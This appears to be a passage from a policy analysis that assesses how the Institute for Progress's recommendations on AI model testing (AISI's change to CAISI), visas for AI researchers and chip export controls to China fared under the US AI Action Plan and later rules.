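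### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

IFP wanted national security officials to know what new models could do, including unreleased American and foreign ones. It thought the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the testing body inside NIST, was the right place to assess this. AISI had a strong technical team, and NIST had industry's trust and could hire flexibly and pay relatively well. But NIST's mission had little to do with national security, and IFP expected AISI to drift toward writing general guidelines unless the White House put pressure on it.

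Recommendation 8 would have given AISI three tasks. AISI would study American and foreign models using technical information, such as unreleased weights and the specifications of foreign chips. It would use its findings to predict the consequences for national security, and report to decision-makers when asked. It would also advise on policy, such as where to set the technical thresholds in export controls.

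In June 2025, before the Action Plan was finished, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into CAISI (NIST, 2025). The Plan then gave CAISI the lead in testing advanced American models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also made CAISI responsible for assessing foreign models for backdoors and other security flaws, and for recruiting leading researchers. Caleb Withers noted in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Plan from the Washington think tank CNAS, that it had at first been unclear whether the center would survive the change of administration.

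This is the closest match among Recommendations 2 to 9, and it counts as adopted, although CAISI lacks the direct reporting line to national security decision-makers that IFP wanted. The Plan also assigns CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which IFP had not asked for.

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it depends on their goodwill, and many have cooperated. NIST (2026) said in May that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do, including things the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part.

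The center has published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including V4 Pro, and has assessed GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, another Chinese company. NIST has also posted a notice on GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. V4 Pro and both GLM models have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could test them. IFP was more interested in models that China had not released, and any work on those would probably be secret.

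IFP's worry about guidelines was partly right. CAISI still produces many of them, including a draft on measuring "uplift" that is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. But measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon is much closer to national security than the general risk guidance IFP had in mind. The draft uses the center's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is consistent with the federal government's recent switch to the term "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

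### Visas for AI researchers

IFP bases its case for immigration on who does AI research in the United States, where most researchers with a PhD were born abroad. It adds that immigrants founded 66 percent of the top AI startups, and that 72 percent of those founders first came on student visas. Both figures match a 2020 CSET study by Tina Huang, Zachary Arnold and Remco Zwetsloot, who looked at the 50 companies on Forbes's 2019 list of promising American AI startups. The study counted a company as immigrant-founded if at least one founder was an immigrant, which is a looser test than IFP's wording suggests. The sample is small and predates the boom that followed ChatGPT. The study supports the claim that foreign students matter a great deal to American AI, but it can't show how many of these companies Americans would have started without them.

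IFP listed a dozen changes, starting with the Labor Department's Schedule A. Before sponsoring most foreign workers for a green card, an employer must advertise the job and show that no qualified American is available. Schedule A exempts occupations with a known shortage, currently nursing and physical therapy, and people of exceptional ability in the sciences and arts. Adding AI jobs would save employers months of paperwork, but it would not create more green cards, because Congress caps the yearly total and each country's share. Researchers from India and China would skip the labor test but still wait in the same green card queue.

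The O-1 visa is more promising because it has no annual cap. It is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability", and the EB-1A green card is its permanent counterpart. Applicants for either can point to awards, press coverage and published articles, but an engineer at a secretive company may have few of these. IFP wanted objective standards for AI workers so officials would know what to accept. It also wanted clear guidance that O-1 holders may plan to stay permanently, and permission for their spouses to work.

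Foreign workers whose visas expire generally have to visit a consulate abroad before they can re-enter the United States, and a delay there can strand them for weeks. The State Department tested visa renewals inside the country in early 2024, and IFP wanted it to resume them for AI researchers and engineers. IFP also proposed a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought about 1,600 German scientists and engineers to the United States after the Second World War, some of them former Nazis. IFP described the program in one line and didn't explain how recruiters would screen people, even though it warned under Recommendation 7 that foreign nationals have stolen trade secrets from leading AI labs.

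### Americans first

The Action Plan gives no reason for leaving out visas. The most likely reason is political. In December 2024, after Trump chose the Indian-born investor Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser, Trump's supporters quarreled in public over the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Elon Musk defended the visa and Steve Bannon attacked it. A proposal to admit more foreign engineers would have restarted that dispute in a document meant to unite the administration.

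The Plan instead promises a "worker-first AI agenda". It recommends tax-free AI training paid for by employers, retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and apprenticeships for electricians and other trades that data centers need. The case for putting Americans first is that employers who can easily hire abroad have less reason to train or pay people at home, and that voters will turn against AI if its benefits go to others. Sam Howell of CNAS thought it made sense to emphasize teaching people to use AI, given how fast AI was spreading, but said the country still needed more engineers and data scientists. An apprenticeship can train an electrician within the life of the Plan, but training a leading AI researcher from scratch takes far longer, so these programs do little about the shortage IFP described.

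On September 19, 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. In his proclamation, he accused employers, especially outsourcing firms, of using the visa to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers. A company that pays a top researcher millions can easily absorb the charge, but it can make a hire unaffordable for a startup or a university lab. Under guidance issued the following month, the payment doesn't normally apply to someone already in the United States who switches from a student visa to an H-1B, which reduces its effect on the people in IFP's statistics.

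A federal judge in Washington upheld the payment in December 2025, in a case brought by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Under the proclamation, it expires after twelve months, in September 2026, unless the president extends it. The government also changed the H-1B lottery for 2026 so that applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those at the lowest get one. This favors well-paid specialists, but the wage levels are relative to others in the same occupation, so a brilliant new graduate can still rank near the bottom.

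The administration gave EB-1A applicants one objective standard, but it differs from what IFP had in mind. Under the "Gold Card" order, which Trump signed on the same day as the H-1B proclamation, a $1 million gift to the government counts as evidence of extraordinary ability.

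## Chip export controls and the assumed race with China

The last three recommendations from the Institute for Progress (IFP) concerned the sale of AI chips abroad. IFP considered access to chips the largest advantage the United States had over China in AI. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that a lack of money had never held his company back but the embargo on high-end chips had. Washington had banned sales of such chips to China in October 2022 and had since widened the ban several times. IFP wanted to keep up the pressure, but it acknowledged that broad bans make American companies less competitive in the markets they lose and may eventually push global supply chains away from American technology. Such bans also do nothing about chips that smugglers already have.

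### Conditional controls and the 1,700-chip exception

Recommendation 10 was that when BIS had a reason to tighten its controls, such as a wave of smuggling, it should exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse from the new restrictions. Chipmakers would then add those features to sell more freely. IFP thought BIS could do this under existing law, and cited a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from export rules if the owner encrypted it to a high standard. Every major American cloud company now offers services that meet the standard. That was an easier case, though, because cloud customers want their data encrypted, while a smuggler has physical possession of the chip and a strong incentive to disable its tracking.

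IFP wanted to start with an exception in the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and which would have required licenses for chip exports to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the exception let limited amounts of computing power go anywhere except countries under an American arms embargo. Each buyer could order the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, with no limit per country. A smuggler could therefore set up 60 shell companies online, in Malaysia or Singapore for example, and order 102,000 chips in total, about as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold.

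IFP proposed cutting the 1,700-chip allowance in countries suspected of smuggling, and letting buyers there have the rest only if the chips had location verification or something similar. It did not say how low the new cap should be. If the cap were 100, the same 60 companies could get only 6,000 untraceable chips, and their other 96,000 would be traceable. Collecting 100,000 untraceable chips would take 1,000 companies, which would be much harder to hide, provided BIS checks the buyers.

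One form of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply proves less, because network delays could also cause it. BIS would also learn of a chip's move to China only after the chip had arrived, when the agency could do no more than cut off the buyer.

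IFP also hoped that Nvidia might sell later chips in fixed sets, with connections to chips outside the set too slow for training a large model, or make the chips depend on a license that restricts who may use them and where. But it insisted that these measures should not introduce "kill switches" that would put off foreign customers. That is hard to reconcile with the license requirement, because a chip that stops working without a valid license effectively has a kill switch.

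### Why memory matters for the H20

Recommendation 11 proposed an ordinary export ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and whose computing power was too low to fall under the existing controls. The H20 is poorly suited to training a model from scratch, but IFP pointed out that it was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at running one.

The reason is its memory. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory at each step. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can do this, limits how fast the answer appears. The last column of the table calculates this limit for a model whose weights take up 70 gigabytes.

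| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Most steps per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 57 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| IFP's proposed limit | 2.0 | 29 |
| Best Chinese chip in early 2025 | 1.6 | 23 |

The table makes the H20 look better than it is for a busy service, because a chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights, and raw calculating speed then matters more. But IFP had good reason to worry about running models as well as training them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gave better answers by using far more computing power on each question, and developers were using existing models to write training data for the next ones.

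IFP wanted to restrict any data center chip packaged with memory faster than 2 terabytes per second. Nvidia could still have sold China a chip slightly better than the best Chinese one, but the restriction was the kind of broad ban whose drawbacks IFP had just described. Location verification could not make it less restrictive, because the H20 was meant for China.

### More money for BIS

Recommendation 12 was to give BIS more money and staff, because IFP said it was short of both and used outdated technology. BIS had asked Congress for an extra $32 million for fiscal year 2025, which IFP put at a quarter of the cost of one F-35 fighter. One shipment of smuggled chips was worth almost twice what BIS spent on enforcing export controls.

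IFP also suggested ways to increase BIS's capacity without a bigger appropriation, all of which would require Congress to act. BIS could charge for some license applications, though an agency partly funded by fees has a reason to keep the applications coming. It could also use part of the fines it collects to reward whistleblowers, or Congress could let private citizens sue violators and keep a share of the penalty. The rewards look more promising, because smuggling needs brokers, shippers and data center staff, who know about it long before an inspector does.

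The Action Plan took up the enforcement proposals. It recommends that agencies explore the use of location verification for advanced chips, though Defense One (2025) overstated this in reporting that the Plan "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips". It also recommends closer monitoring in countries where buyers are likely to divert chips. Both of IFP's recommendations here count as partly adopted, because the Plan promises no money for BIS and doesn't offer chipmakers an exemption in return for better chips, which was the point of Recommendation 10. Recommendation 11 is absent. The administration had already tried it and reversed course before the Plan came out, stopping H20 sales in April 2025, a month after IFP's submission, and allowing them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

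### From the H20 to the H200

BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies would have had to comply with it, according to Kharon, a research company. This removed the exception that IFP wanted to repair, along with the limit it applied to. For the next 18 months, a company in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no license for any number of advanced chips, unless it had a Chinese parent or was buying for someone who did.

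The administration then had to decide whether to let Nvidia sell China a chip stronger than the H20. In October 2025 Nvidia was lobbying to sell the B30A, a chip from its newest generation, Blackwell. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a paper for IFP, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) judged from the B30A's reported specifications that it would give buyers roughly the capabilities of Nvidia's flagship. Trump ruled out such sales in early November, days after agreeing to a one-year trade truce with Beijing. He told *60 Minutes* that only the United States would have the most advanced chips, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) reports.

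*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), IFP's next paper, examined what would follow from exporting different quantities of H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation along with the H100. It came out on December 7, and almost immediately IFP added a note that the government was reportedly about to allow the sales. Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States. IFP estimated that without restrictions China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in the following year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited that figure and argued that the number sold mattered most, because a few hundred thousand chips would help China much less than several million.

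Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, more than three times the limit IFP had proposed. The rule allows Nvidia to send China at most half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States, and Nvidia must show that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory tests samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. These controls are conditional in a sense, but the conditions concern Nvidia's chip supply and the buyer's procedures, and none of them rewards Nvidia for making the chip itself harder to misuse.

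Beijing then did more than Washington to limit the trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies but Beijing held up large-scale imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 H200 chips each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter.

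### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling cases have grown since IFP wrote its proposals. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing American reports. The alleged shipments were worth nearly 80 times the increase BIS had requested.

The Megaspeed case suggests that money is only part of the problem. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS evidently had the staff to investigate, but in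 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to answer senators' questions about smuggling on December 3.

Chinese companies could also legally rent access to chips they could not buy. Since 2009, BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power is not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A customer in Beijing could therefore use a chip in Malaysia, and the chip would pass every location check.

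A rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license for chips they know will go to a data center supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores below 21,000, so the threshold is more than 570 of them, counted across all the sites an operator links together. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators, which would be enough for running models but awkward for training a large one.

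The same rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which is close to the list of high-risk countries IFP wanted. But it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements, whereas IFP would have exempted chips with location verification. An honest Malaysian buyer therefore gains nothing under the rule by choosing chips that report their position. IFP's plan for a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also assumed that BIS would be in charge, but BIS did not write this rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*,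 that they had never seen this happen before.

Congress may make chip tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in November 2026 they were negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 may not require Nvidia to do so. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chips, and that a smuggler who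 knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand.

### The case for a race, and two ways to win it

IFP called BIS's controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China catching up with the United States in AI. The best argument for controls is that a lead in computing power compounds. According to the Carnegie Endowment, more chips make better products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research, which also takes a lot of chips. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. The Council on Foreign Relations adds a military argument, that China's armed forces are actively seeking Nvidia chips.

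The White House also believed it was in a race "to achieve global dominance", but it hoped to win partly by selling American AI abroad. CNAS (2025) contrasted the Action Plan's promotion of these exports with the Biden administration's reliance on restricting them. Switching away from American chips is expensive for a country that has built its data centers and software around them. Some analysts apply the argument for selling to China itself. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and fund the next generation of American chips, so it objects to the 25 percent fee. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that a ban pushes China to build up its own industry, which is close to what IFP had conceded.

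Which of these is right depends a good deal on where AI is heading. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses an article by Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argue that if superintelligence is within reach, rivals will find it hard to copy quickly, and the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off instead, market share matters more than a lead of a year or two. Progress in 2026 has shown no sign of leveling off, which strengthens IFP's case.

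### What 2026 showed about China's position

The evidence on chip output also favors IFP. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a newsletter from late 2025, quotes estimates that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce only 1 to 4 percent as much as American chip companies in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. These were forecasts by opponents of chip sales. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies had 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. This can be true even if Huawei's output is low, because the controls themselves keep China's market small. The figures do show Chinese customers switching, as IFP feared.

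Training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, so 10,000 H200s alone will not bring a Chinese internet company level with the leading AI developers, though it may already have other chips.

China's best models trail the leading American ones by some months, which is a small gap if China has such a small fraction of the chips. This complicates IFP's argument. Smuggled and rented chips may partly explain the small gap, as may training on the answers of American models. If so, the controls leak, and better enforcement would widen the gap. But talent and clever engineering probably contribute too, and export controls do little about either. "Main obstacle" is still a reasonable description of China's lack of chips, but "perhaps only" was an overstatement.

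Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is a problem for both ITIF's and IFP's arguments. ITIF expected sales to keep China's leading companies dependent on American technology, but Beijing refused the chips to avoid that dependence. IFP's claim also fits badly with the refusal, because a government whose first aim was to catch up in AI as fast as possible would probably not leave 600,000 powerful chips in a warehouse. Controls on chipmaking equipment still limit what Chinese factories can produce, so American policy matters even when Beijing turns Nvidia away.

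### Whether China is running the same race

Critics who doubt that there is a race would take the warehouse as evidence. They argue that China's government mainly wants AI in its factories and public services, built on technology it controls, and that Americans have projected their own contest for superintelligence onto it. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is largely about adopting AI across the economy. But DeepSeek's founder complained about chips, and other Chinese companies also want as many as they can get. It seems likely that some Chinese developers are in the race IFP described while their government has other priorities, at least for now. Those priorities could change quickly if Beijing came to share Washington's view of the race.

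That possibility underlies a second criticism, that talk of a race helps cause one. If each government thinks the other is racing, each has a reason to hurry and to treat safety testing as a delay, even if it is wrong about the other. IFP described the same competitive pressure among American developers who skimp on security. An embargo and an American strategy that promises global dominance both give Chinese officials a reason to expect the worst.

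Defenders of the controls can reply that a long lead gives a country room to slow down and be careful, which it lacks when a rival is close behind. That argument supports the controls only if the leader intends to use its lead that way. IFP at least wanted to use some of the advantage for security and for research into how models work. The Action Plan sets no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down.
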